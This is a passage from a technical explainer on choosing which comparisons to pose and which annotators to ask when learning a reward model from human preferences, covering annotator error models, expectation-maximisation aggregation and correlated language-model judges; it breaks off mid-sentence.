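# Choosing which annotator to ask and which comparison to pose when learning a reward from preferences

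## The choice of comparison and annotator, and why the two interact

Reward learning is a method for giving a machine an objective that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. People look at samples of the machine's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. An algorithm then uses their choices to learn a reward function, which assigns a number to every option. Developers of large language models use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then train the language model to favour responses with a high reward. Roboticists use the same method to learn how people want a car or a mechanical arm to move.

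Every answer takes time or money, and some annotators answer better than others. Whoever collects the answers must therefore repeatedly choose which two options to show (the comparison) and whom to ask (the annotator). These choices interact because an annotator who is excellent on one comparison can be nearly useless on the next, and because each answer is evidence about the annotator as well as about the options.

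### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than giving scores or demonstrations. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note that people cannot reliably score a single robot movement, and that even experts struggle to demonstrate a good one on a robot with many joints. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) argue that annotators compare two documents faster and with fewer errors than they grade one on a fine scale.

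The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If options A and B have rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a person prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=r(A)-r(B).$$

The quantity $\Delta$ is the reward gap. At a gap of 0, either option is equally likely to be chosen. The better option is chosen 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3 (own arithmetic). Because the formula depends only on the gap, adding ten to every reward would change no probability. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

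A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could score one by one, so the reward is usually a function of features. In the simplest case it is $r(A)=\theta^\top\phi(A)$, where $\phi(A)$ is a list of numbers describing option $A$. A pretrained network can supply these numbers, and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights, called the reward parameters. The learner starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over $\theta$. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate $\theta$ by the probability of that answer under that $\theta$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Because all options share the same $\theta$, one answer about two responses also shifts the estimated reward of responses that no annotator has seen.

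Some comparisons are much more informative than others. If one option is plainly superior, any competent annotator will choose it, so the answer will hardly change the belief. Choosing comparisons at random spends much of the budget on such cases, and the budget covers only a small fraction of the possible questions. Chen and colleagues ranked 491 documents by reading difficulty using judgments from 624 annotators. There were 120,295 possible pairs of documents and some 75 million ways to assign a pair to an annotator (own arithmetic), of which they paid for 12,728. Active learning uses the current belief to choose the next question.

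### Entropy and mutual information

To rank questions by what they will teach, one needs a measure of uncertainty, and a coin under a cup is enough to introduce it. If the coin shows heads with probability $p$, its entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that shows heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

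Now a friend peeks under the cup and reports what she saw. The mutual information between the coin and her report is the coin's entropy before the report minus its average entropy afterward. If the coin is fair and the friend is always right, this is 1 bit. Information falls much faster than accuracy, so a friend who is right 75% of the time supplies only 0.19 bits, and one who is right half the time supplies none (own arithmetic).

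There is a second way to compute the same number: take the entropy of the report and subtract the part that comes from the friend's own errors. If she is right with probability $\eta$,

$$I=H\big(p\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)\big)-H(\eta).$$

Biyik and colleagues choose comparisons by the same principle, with the reward parameters in place of the coin and the annotator's answer in place of the report. They pick the comparison that maximises $H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}[H(\theta\mid\text{answer})]$. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for all but tiny problems, so they choose only the best next question.

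### The task, step by step

Suppose we have a pool of comparisons, a pool of annotators and a budget of $T$ answers. Each annotator $j$ has an unknown reliability $\rho_j$, which stands for whatever numbers describe how well that person's answers track the reward. A query puts one comparison $q$ to one annotator $j$. The belief $b_t(\theta,\rho)$ is a joint distribution over the reward and all the reliabilities. Each round runs as follows.

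1. Compute a score $A_t(q,j)$ for every possible query, for instance the mutual information above.
2. Put the highest-scoring comparison to the annotator who belongs to that score, and record the answer $y_t$.
3. Update the belief: $b_{t+1}(\theta,\rho)\propto P(y_t\mid q_t,j_t,\theta,\rho_{j_t})\,b_t(\theta,\rho)$.
4. Stop once $T$ answers are in; otherwise return to the first step.

Chen and colleagues set out essentially this loop for ranking. In the third step, the estimates of the reward and of the annotators affect each other. Suppose an annotator prefers an option that everybody else's answers place lower. The others may be wrong about the option, or this annotator may be careless. The update revises the learner's estimates of both the option and the annotator, with the larger change to whichever it was less sure of. The new estimate of the annotator then changes the weight of every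 answer that person has given.

The simplest budget is a number of answers. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 60 active learning methods for classification. In its framework, the price of an answer can depend on the annotator's wage and on how long the item takes, and the learner can send an item to a second annotator after one has already labelled it. The loop is greedy, looking only one answer ahead. The learner in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) instead plans several steps ahead, and at each step it also decides whether asking anyone is worth the price.

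### Where choosing in sequence goes wrong

Herde and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing a query. In sequential selection, the learner first chooses the most useful comparison and then the best annotator for it. In joint selection, it scores every pairing of comparison and annotator. Sequential selection requires less computation.

Suppose two comparisons are open (the arithmetic throughout is my own). The first is between two legal answers, and the learner's belief about which is better is 50/50. The best annotator available for legal questions is right 55% of the time. The second is between two pieces of code, where the belief is already 80/20 and one annotator is right 95% of the time. A sequential learner compares the entropies, 1 bit for the legal comparison and 0.72 bits for the code comparison, and chooses the legal one.

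With $p=0.5$ and $\eta=0.55$, the legal query yields $1-0.993=0.007$ bits. For the coding query, the annotator will name the favoured option with probability $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=0.77$, so the answer has an entropy of 0.778 bits. Subtracting the 0.286 bits that come from the annotator's errors leaves 0.49 bits, 68 times as much as the legal query yields. A legal answer raises the belief in the option it names from 50% to 55%. The belief in the favoured coding option starts at 80% and moves to about 99% if the annotator names that option, or to 17% if the annotator names the other.

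The sequential learner fails at its first step, when it uses entropy to choose a comparison. Entropy measures how much there is to learn about a comparison, not how much the learner will learn from the annotators it has. Herde and colleagues object more generally that nothing guarantees that any annotator is good enough on the item chosen first.

Sequential selection, in either order, picks the same query as joint selection when each annotator has a known accuracy above one half that is the same on all comparisons, and all annotators charge the same price. By the formula above, the most accurate annotator is then the best choice for every comparison, and the most uncertain comparison is the best choice for every annotator. Joint selection can therefore have an advantage only when reliability varies between comparisons or is unknown, or when prices differ.

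The first of these conditions seems likely to hold in practice. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) starts from the observation that one person may know some parts of a task well and others badly. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each annotator a separate reliability for each category of prompt, such as law or mathematics. Reliability can also vary with the reward gap alone. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an option A that is only slightly better than B. A flawless annotator picks A every time, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. An annotator who sometimes confuses close options picks B now and then, and the learner can infer from the mix of answers that the gap is small. So the more error-prone annotator can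 be the better one to ask, depending on the comparison.

When an annotator's reliability is unknown, which comparison to pose also depends on what the learner still needs to know about the annotator. Suppose a new annotator is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or to be guessing. On a 50/50 comparison, one answer gives 0.15 bits about which option is better (again my own arithmetic). It gives no information about the annotator, because both kinds would name either option half the time. On a comparison whose right answer is already known, one answer gives 0.21 bits about the annotator and none about the options.

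Joint selection requires a reliability estimate for every pairing of annotator and comparison, while sequential selection requires estimates only for the comparison already chosen. The joint estimates must also be accurate in size, because they enter the score directly, whereas a sequential learner only needs to rank the annotators correctly. Herde and colleagues warn that bad estimates will therefore spoil the choice of comparison too. The legal and coding example is robust to this. If the coding annotator were right only 60% of the time, the query would still yield 0.019 bits, against 0.007 for the alternative. Where scores are closer together, an error of that size could easily reverse the choice.

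### How the idea developed

Early active learning assumed a single annotator, called an oracle, who always answers and never errs, and it took no account of cost. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) called these assumptions unrealistic in *Proactive learning*. Their methods, as Herde and colleagues classify them, multiply the estimated usefulness of an item by the estimated performance of an annotator and choose the pair with the highest product. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* also dropped the assumption that the learner knows beforehand how accurate each source is.

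Cheap online labour made the problem more pressing. *Active Learning from Crowds* (2011), by Yan and colleagues, started from the point that labels still cost something even when annotators are plentiful. A companion workshop paper by Yan, Fung and colleagues, *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources*, stated that the learner has to select a source as well as a data point. In their reviews, Herde and colleagues classify the work as joint selection, whereas Chen and colleagues describe it as mainly finding an annotator for an item already selected.

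Chen and colleagues extended the joint choice to pairwise comparisons in 2013. Their algorithm, Crowd-BT, scores every combination of two objects and one annotator by expected information gain. They had search engines and rankings in mind, and when the question came up again in reward learning about a decade later, researchers studied the two choices separately. Daniels-Koch and Freedman began the work on annotator selection in reward learning in 2022. Two papers followed in 2023, one by Barnett and colleagues and one by Freedman and colleagues, and both drew comparisons at random to isolate the choice of annotator. Barnett and colleagues add that an existing method for choosing comparisons could easily be plugged in, but their algorithm chooses the comparison before the annotator, so the result would be sequential selection, with the weakness described above.

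In 2024, Liu and colleagues combined the choice of comparison with the choice of annotator for language-model feedback. Of the six closely related RLHF papers they compare with their own, three choose only the comparison and three only the annotator. Their dual method chooses both according to how precise the resulting reward estimate would be, although the main theory assumes that each annotator's reliability is known. A 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues writes the joint choice as a general design problem without specifying the score.

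### The shared-reward assumption

Nearly all of this work assumes that there is a single reward, that every annotator judges by it, and that annotators differ only in how much error they add. Freedman and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They model annotators who share one utility function and differ in expertise or context, and they set aside conflicts of values as an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

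The premise that annotators disagree only because some of them make mistakes is easy to accept for some tasks. The documents that Chen and colleagues ranked had reference grades from 1 to 12, so an annotator who put a first-grade text above a twelfth-grade one had made a mistake. The premise is harder to accept for chatbot responses, because two people may both read a blunt medical answer carefully and still differ on whether it should be gentler. Freedman and colleagues cite three well-known RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, but the disagreement rate alone cannot show how much came from carelessness and how much from different preferences.

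The premise excludes that second kind of difference. A model with one $\theta$ and a reliability for each person can't represent a sincere preference that conflicts with those of the other annotators, so it treats the preference as error, and a selection rule may then stop asking the person who holds it. The effect can be stronger in Crowd-BT, which treats an annotator whose estimated accuracy is close to zero as a good source with the sign reversed. This makes sense for someone who misread the instructions, but when an annotator has opposite values, it means that each of their answers counts as evidence for the view they reject.

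Without the premise, the first step is to decide what the learner should estimate. The 2026 survey lists several candidates, including a reward averaged over everyone, a separate reward for each group and a personal reward for each user. It also raises the question of when sparse and conflicting comparisons could identify any of them.

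## Choosing a model of annotator error

To update its belief, the learner needs a formula for $P(y\mid q,j,\theta,\rho_j)$, the probability that annotator $j$ gives answer $y$ to comparison $q$. Choosing this formula means assuming what kind of mistakes annotators make, and that assumption affects which annotators the learner asks. The four models below all use the reward gap $\Delta$ and the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, so the Bradley-Terry probability is $\sigma(\Delta)$.

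### One accuracy per annotator

Crowd-BT describes each annotator by a single accuracy $\eta_j$. On each occasion the Bradley-Terry model determines which option is truly preferred. The annotator reports that preference with probability $\eta_j$ and the opposite one otherwise:

$$P_j(A\succ B)=\eta_j\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

An annotator with $\eta=1$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, and one with $\eta=0.5$ picks either option with equal probability. The formula also describes inattention. With $\eta=0.8$, it reduces to $0.6\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.2$, the choice probability for someone who guesses at random on 40% of comparisons and follows Bradley-Terry on the rest.

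The example of the friend with the coin was simpler because the truth was fixed and the chance of a right answer was the same every time. In Crowd-BT, the share choosing A approaches one half as the options get closer in quality, so the answers also provide information about the size of the gap.

### One rationality per annotator

Most work on reward learning that distinguishes between annotators uses a rationality parameter instead:

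$$P_j(A\succ B)=\sigma(\beta_j\Delta).$$

Here $\beta=0$ means the annotator guesses, $\beta=1$ gives back Bradley-Terry, and a very large $\beta$ means the annotator almost never chooses the worse option. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive the formula from Thurstone's 1927 idea that an annotator forms a noisy impression of each option and picks the option with the higher impression. Each impression equals the option's true reward plus random noise divided by $\beta$. Noise from a Gumbel distribution gives exactly the formula above, while normal noise gives $\Phi(\beta\Delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The model also covers rankings of three or more options, which Crowd-BT does not easily extend to.

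The table gives the chance of choosing the better option (own arithmetic).

| Annotator | Small gap, Δ = 0.5 | Medium gap, Δ = 2 | Large gap, Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (η = 1 or β = 1) | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Fixed truth, accuracy 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | 57% | 73% | 80% |
| Rationality, β = 0.5 | 56% | 73% | 92% |

The last two annotators differ noticeably only on easy comparisons. The Crowd-BT annotator reverses one true preference in five, however easy the comparison, so their accuracy never exceeds 80%. The annotator with $\beta=0.5$ makes most of their mistakes on close comparisons and would reach 99% accuracy at a gap of 10.

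The choice of error model changes which annotator should get which comparison. Suppose the learner knows the size of a gap but not which option is better, as when one of two solutions to an equation must be wrong, and a Bradley-Terry annotator costs twice as much as a careless one. If the careless annotator has $\beta=0.5$, the expensive one supplies 1.5 times as much information at a gap of 5 and 3.9 times as much at a gap of 0.5 (own arithmetic), so the cheap annotator should get the wide gaps and the expensive one the close ones. If the careless annotator has $\eta=0.8$, the ratios are 3.5 and 2.8, and the expensive annotator is worth the money for both.

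An accidental click also affects the two models differently. Under the $\beta$ model, an excellent annotator with $\beta=3$ would choose the worse of two options five apart about three times in ten million. After one such answer, the learner must sharply lower its estimate of the annotator's $\beta$ or of the gap. A Crowd-BT annotator with $\eta=0.95$ makes the same mistake about 6% of the time, so one such answer changes the estimates little. I would therefore start with $\eta$ for an anonymous crowd whose members rush or misread the question, and with $\beta$ for people who try hard and sometimes can't tell the options apart. One can also give each annotator both parameters, but this requires more answers from each.

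Results on real data do not settle the choice. Chen and colleagues used their reading-difficulty judgments to compare plain Bradley-Terry, Crowd-BT and a model that, like $\beta$, lets the noise vary between annotators. At the setting where all three did best, the models ordered 68.2%, 69.8% and 68.6% of document pairs correctly, respectively. Jin and colleagues later reported that their own $\beta$-type model beat existing methods on data that again included judgments of how difficult English texts are. Each team found that its own model did best, and Chen and colleagues' model, Crowd-BT, beat the one with varying noise by about one percentage point.

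In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first proof that, when annotators differ in $\beta$, estimating a separate $\beta$ for each produces strictly more precise scores than treating everyone alike. The proof holds in the limit of many answers. Their variance formula subtracts the information used to estimate the $\beta$s, and with only a handful of answers per person this loss could exceed the gain.

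Both models treat every answer as an independent random draw, which implies that asking the same person the same question twice is useful. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a different assumption. Each annotator has fixed biases about particular responses and would always give the same answer to the same question, so the randomness comes from which annotator the developer asks. The two accounts predict the same percentages across a crowd, but under the second, repeating a question to the same annotator adds no information. A selection rule based on independent noise may keep choosing the same annotator and comparison, so it seems safer to forbid repeats.

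### A preference for the first or second position

A more general model comes from Dawid and Skene, whose work Chen and colleagues cite as an early treatment of annotator quality. It gives every annotator a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each answer for each true label. This suits labels with a fixed meaning, such as "safe" and "unsafe", because an annotator may label unsafe texts as safe far more often than they label safe texts as unsafe.

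In a comparison of two options, the possible truths are "the first is better" and "the second is better". If the software shuffles the order, these labels refer only to positions on the screen, and the matrix has two free numbers:

$$P_j(\text{says first}\mid\text{first better})=\eta_j+b_j,\qquad P_j(\text{says second}\mid\text{second better})=\eta_j-b_j.$$

The first number, $\eta_j$, is the ordinary accuracy, here for a fixed truth. The second, $b_j$, measures a preference for the first position. If an annotator has $\eta=0.8$ and $b=0.1$ and the learner begins at 50/50, the answer "first" raises the belief in the first option to 75%. The answer "second" raises the belief in the second option to 87.5%, because this annotator gives that answer less often. A learner that ignored position would move to 80% either way. The answer carries 0.30 bits if the learner takes position into account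 and about 0.28 if it does not (own arithmetic).

When the order of the options is shuffled, modelling a mild position preference helps little. Without shuffling, if a new model's response always appears on the left, a habit of clicking left looks the same as a preference for the new model, and no error model can separate the two. When a position preference is strong, one can add it to the $\beta$ model too, by writing $\sigma(\beta_j\Delta+b_j)$ with the first option as A.

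### A rationality for each topic

The three models so far give an annotator the same parameters on every subject. The category-by-category reliability of Liu and colleagues is a $\beta$ for each annotator $j$ and category $k$:

$$P_j(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_j^{(k)}\Delta\big).$$

Daniels-Koch and Freedman had gone further in 2022 by letting $\beta_j$ depend on the two options being compared. Their experiment used four simulated teachers and two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Each teacher was most reliable in one region of the task, and its $\beta$ fell with distance from that region. When an existing learning algorithm picked teachers at random, its average final score was 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. Always asking the teacher with the highest $\beta$ for each comparison raised the scores to 756 and 890.

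The walking result is clear, but on the pole task the standard deviation over five runs was more than 330 under both rules, so the size of the gain there is uncertain. The algorithm also had direct access to each teacher's true $\beta$, which no real learner has. The experiment shows that a learner could benefit from expertise if it varied in this way, but not that human expertise does vary in this way, because the researchers built the variation in.

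In their setup, every teacher also has a low $\beta$ for a pair whose options lie in different teachers' domains, so no choice of annotator helps. Choosing pairs of similar options avoids this, but the score on the pole task fell to 580, possibly because the learner gains little from comparing similar options. Favouring pairs of similar options whose predicted rewards were still in dispute brought the score back to 794.

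Liu and colleagues moved from simulated teachers to human data, building 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, then estimated $\beta$ by group and topic. We can learn more about real people from this than from the 2022 experiment, though only about groups, not individuals. None of the five rival methods they tested gave each group one $\beta$ for all topics, so we can't tell from the results how much dividing by topic contributed. A low $\beta$ on PRISM may reflect different preferences as well as error, since the ratings record what each person liked.

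There are 308 pairings of group and topic, and training on four fifths of the data leaves about 110 comparisons for each. If every reward gap were known and equal to 1, that many answers would be enough to estimate a true $\beta$ of 1 to within roughly 0.4 either way, at 95% confidence (own arithmetic). Single crowd workers answer too few comparisons to estimate a separate $\beta$ for each topic. Chen and colleagues capped each annotator at 40 judgments, which over 22 topics would be fewer than two per topic. Using a $\beta$ per topic is therefore suited to a small panel of specialists who each answer hundreds of comparisons, or to groups large enough to provide sufficient pooled answers.

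### Annotators who answer backwards

When $\eta$ is below 0.5, the second term of the Crowd-BT formula outweighs the first, so the model reverses the answers of someone who misread the instructions. Reversing them can save a lot of information. If a comparison has a fixed correct answer and the prior belief is 50/50, someone who is right 10% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, exactly as much as someone who is right 90% of the time.

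If a model requires $\beta\ge0$, no value of $\beta$ describes this person. The best fit is $\beta=0$, which treats their answers as guesses and so discards them. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to models that vary only the noise. Jin and colleagues answer it by allowing $\beta$ to be negative, so that its size measures how consistent the annotator is and its sign shows whether to trust or reverse the answers. A negative $\beta$ carries the same risk for sincere dissenters as an accuracy below 0.5.

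Allowing reversal makes the direction of the ranking ambiguous. Negating the reward, so that every gap $\Delta$ becomes $-\Delta$, and replacing every $\eta_j$ by $1-\eta_j$ swaps the two terms of the Crowd-BT formula and leaves every probability unchanged. The answers alone therefore can't distinguish a crowd that is mostly right about one ranking from a crowd that is mostly wrong about its reverse.

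Chen and colleagues simulated 100 items and 100 annotators with an average accuracy of one third, and drew 400 pairs, each judged by ten annotators. When the fitting procedure started by assuming that every annotator was perfect, it ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly, so its ranking was nearly the reverse of the true one. When it started from each annotator's results on five gold comparisons, whose right answers are known, it ordered 89.7% correctly. With an average accuracy of two thirds, both starting points gave 86.9%.

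Breaking the tie takes something besides the annotators' comparisons, such as a set of gold comparisons or a prior belief that most annotators are right more often than not. Requiring $\beta\ge0$ also breaks it, by assuming that no annotator tends to answer backwards.

### Fixing the scale

The $\beta$ model has a scale ambiguity. With linear rewards, the probability of an answer is $\sigma(\beta_j\,\theta^\top z)$, where $z=\phi(A)-\phi(B)$, so doubling $\theta$ and halving every $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged. A statement such as "this annotator has a rationality of 2" is therefore meaningful only once the scale is fixed, for instance by setting one annotator's $\beta$, the average $\beta$, or the length of $\theta$ to 1.

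When each item has its own score, one can also add a constant to all scores without changing the gaps between them. Xie and colleagues suggest either centring the scores on zero or setting the average $\beta$ to 1, but a fit needs both, because the first fixes only the shift and the second only the scale. Jin and colleagues constrain only the sum of the scores, so the scale depends on where their algorithm starts. This doesn't affect the ranking or the ratios between annotators' $\beta$ values.

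A model can also fix more parameters than it needs to set the scale. For the PRISM data, Liu and colleagues set $\beta_j^{(1)}=1$ for all 14 groups. With a reward whose features are shared across topics, fixing this value for one group would have been enough. The other 13 constraints assume that all groups are equally reliable on the first topic. A learner that makes this assumption has no basis for choosing one group over another on that topic, however much the groups differ.

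### Linking the annotators

Suppose Ann chooses the better option 88% of the time on one comparison and Ben does so 73% of the time on another. Ann may be more reliable, or she may have had the easier comparison. If both percentages come from the same comparison, Ann is more reliable. The log-odds of a right answer, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability and $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the options. They are about 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so Ann's $\beta$ is about twice Ben's, whatever the size of the gap.

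Freedman and colleagues state this as a theorem. Answers to one pair determine $\beta$ up to a factor that depends on the gap, so asking every annotator about the same pair puts their $\beta$ estimates on one scale. They tested the method on two simulated teachers with $\beta$ of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. With an error that size, the method can distinguish a guesser from a competent teacher but would not distinguish two good teachers.

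Annotators don't all have to answer the same pair. If Ann and Ben share one comparison, and Ben and Carla share another, Ben connects all three. The items' scores also need connections. Chen and colleagues draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison and require a path from every item to every other. If one group of items has won every comparison against the rest, the best-fitting distance between the two groups is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against each real item. This makes the estimates finite, but the distance between such groups then depends partly on the invented comparisons.

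In language-model training, almost no shared items link the comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that $N$ responses typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons, so each response appears once. Estimating a separate score for every response would take at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. The shared $\theta$ connects the data instead, placing even annotators who have never seen the same text on one scale, provided that the features capture what makes a response good.

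These links can fail between topics. If legal and mathematical responses have no features in common, $\theta$ splits into a legal part and a mathematical part, each with its own free scale. A low product of $\beta$ and $\theta$ in mathematics could then mean that all the annotators are worse at mathematics, or that the mathematical responses are closer in quality. The learner can still rank annotators within mathematics, and its predictions do not suffer, but there would be no support for a claim that people are less reliable on mathematics than on law. Comparing a legal response with a mathematical one could connect the scales, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to responses to the same prompt. However, one would still have to decide which of the annotator's two $\beta$s applies to such a comparison.

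## Estimating reliability and reward from the same answers

The annotators' accuracies and the better option in each comparison are usually both unknown. Knowing the better options would let the learner measure an annotator's accuracy by counting mistakes, and knowing the accuracies would let it weight the annotators' answers to work out which options were better. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in patient records, where many entries contain errors and the true answer is not available. The method starts with a guess at one set of unknowns, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats.

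### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

The general technique is called expectation-maximisation (EM). The simplest version for comparisons assumes that each annotator $j$ has a single accuracy $\eta_j$ and that each comparison has a fixed right answer.

1. Start from the votes. If two of three annotators chose the first option, give that option a probability of 2/3 of being better.
2. Estimate the accuracies (the maximisation step). An annotator's accuracy is the average probability, over all the comparisons they answered, that the option they chose is the better one.
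3. Recompute the probabilities (the expectation step). Write $y_{ij}=1$ if annotator $j$ chose the first option in comparison $i$ and $y_{ij}=-1$ if they chose the second. The probability $p_i$ that the first option is better then follows from

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\sum_j y_{ij}\,\ln\frac{\eta_j}{1-\eta_j}.$$

4. Return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

The formula in step 3 is a weighted vote. An annotator who guesses at random ($\eta_j=0.5$) gets zero weight, and weights grow without limit as accuracy approaches 1. Dawid and Skene's full model replaces each annotator's single accuracy $\eta_j$ with a confusion matrix, and also estimates how common each true answer is.

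Each round either makes the observed answers more probable under the model or leaves their probability unchanged, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". If every comparison started at 50/50, every accuracy would come out at 0.5, every weight would be zero, and the next round would return 50/50 again. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) recommends starting from the majority vote for this reason.

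Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, each answer the same five comparisons. A and B always agree, and C disagrees with them on two. The table applies the procedure to these answers (own arithmetic).

| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | Belief in A and B's choice where C disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 67% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.60 | over 99.99% |

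In the first round, A gets full credit for the three unanimous comparisons and two thirds of the credit for the other two, which gives $(3+4/3)/5=0.87$. C gets only one third of the credit for those two, which gives $(3+2/3)/5=0.73$. The learner then gives more weight to the votes of A and B and less to C's, so C gets even less credit for the disputed comparisons in the next round. After three rounds, the learner treats A and B as practically infallible based on five answers each.

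Learning weights for annotators can be much more accurate than counting their votes. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, construct a case in which most of the crowd answers at random. As more people vote, the error of Dawid and Skene's estimator shrinks exponentially, but majority voting never converges to the truth. They also found that majority voting, unlike Dawid and Skene's estimator, is robust when the assumed error model is wrong.

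### Annotators who make the same mistakes

The example depends heavily on the model's assumption that annotators err independently given the right answer. Two independent people seldom make the same two mistakes, so under the model, C is more likely to be the one who erred. If A and B are always right and C is right 60% of the time, the recorded answers are 29 times as probable as they are if C is always right and A and B are each right 60% of the time (own arithmetic).

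Now suppose that A and B follow the same faulty guideline, or are two copies of one language model, so that B always repeats A's answer. Together they then provide only as much evidence as one annotator, and the two explanations fit the data equally well. If C was right on both disputed comparisons, the procedure has wrongly lowered C's estimated reliability to 0.6 and given two wrong answers probabilities near 1. Running it longer only pushes those probabilities closer to 1. A single gold comparison would help far more. If it showed that C was right on one of the disputed comparisons, the same procedure would end with C's reliability at 1 and A's and B's at 0.6.

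*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models used as annotators are likely to share mistakes because they share training data, model families and training methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel of nine supplied only as much evidence as 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges would, and that established aggregation methods could not make up the difference. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation $c$, then $n$ judges are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)c)$ independent ones. The panel's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones (own arithmetic).

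One response is to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows judges' answers to be dependent even given the true label. *JABER* (2026) maintains a joint distribution over whether the current label is right and whether the judges share a bias, and updates it as judgments arrive. Agreement can then be evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias. This seems well suited to choosing annotators, since the learner can infer that another judge from the same family would add little information and that a different kind of annotator might show which explanation is right.

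### Replacing separate labels with a reward model

Dawid and Skene's method infers the right answer to each comparison separately, so a comparison that only one person has answered gives no information about that person's accuracy. Suppose the learner currently puts Dan's accuracy at 0.8, and Dan alone answers a new comparison. The expectation step gives his choice an 80% chance of being right, and the maximisation step credits him with 0.8 of a right answer, so his estimated accuracy stays at 0.8. The method therefore needs several people to answer the same comparisons, which means that a fixed number of answers covers fewer comparisons.

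A reward model removes this requirement. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, let the features of the two options supply a starting belief about which is better. In the notation of linear rewards, with $z_i$ the difference between the options' features, the expectation step becomes

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\theta^\top z_i+\sum_j y_{ij}\,\ln\frac{\eta_j}{1-\eta_j}.$$

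The maximisation step then also refits $\theta$, using the probabilities $p_i$ as soft labels. (Gupta and Narayanan fit it with a ranking method that only approximates the likelihood.)

The learner can estimate Dan's reliability even from a comparison nobody else answered. If answers to other comparisons imply that the first option is ahead by a gap of 3, the learner starts with a 95% belief that the first option is better. When Dan chooses the second, that belief falls only to 83%, so he gets credit for 0.17 of a right answer instead of 0.8 (own arithmetic).

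Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, rely on this in simulated robot control. Each annotator compares a private set of movements, and a neural network learns the shared reward together with a signed $\beta$ for each annotator. The learner adjusts $\beta_j$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i\big[t_i-\sigma(\beta_j\Delta_i)\big]\Delta_i,$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_i$ is the gap under the current reward. Answers that agree with the current reward raise $\beta_j$ and answers that oppose it lower $\beta_j$, whether or not the reward is correct. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero everywhere, which gives all annotators equal influence, so the more numerous side determines the direction of the reward before the $\beta$s separate. In synthetic experiments with a reliable majority, the method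 found the right direction in about 99% of settings.

However, the reward model doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. If most annotators favour longer responses regardless of quality, $\theta$ will include a bonus for length. An annotator who ignores length will then look unreliable, even on comparisons that nobody else has seen. An annotator who sincerely holds a minority preference would look unreliable for the same reason.

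### Fitting all the parameters at once

Joint maximum likelihood looks for the rewards and reliabilities that together make the recorded answers most probable. For Crowd-BT, Chen and colleagues maximise

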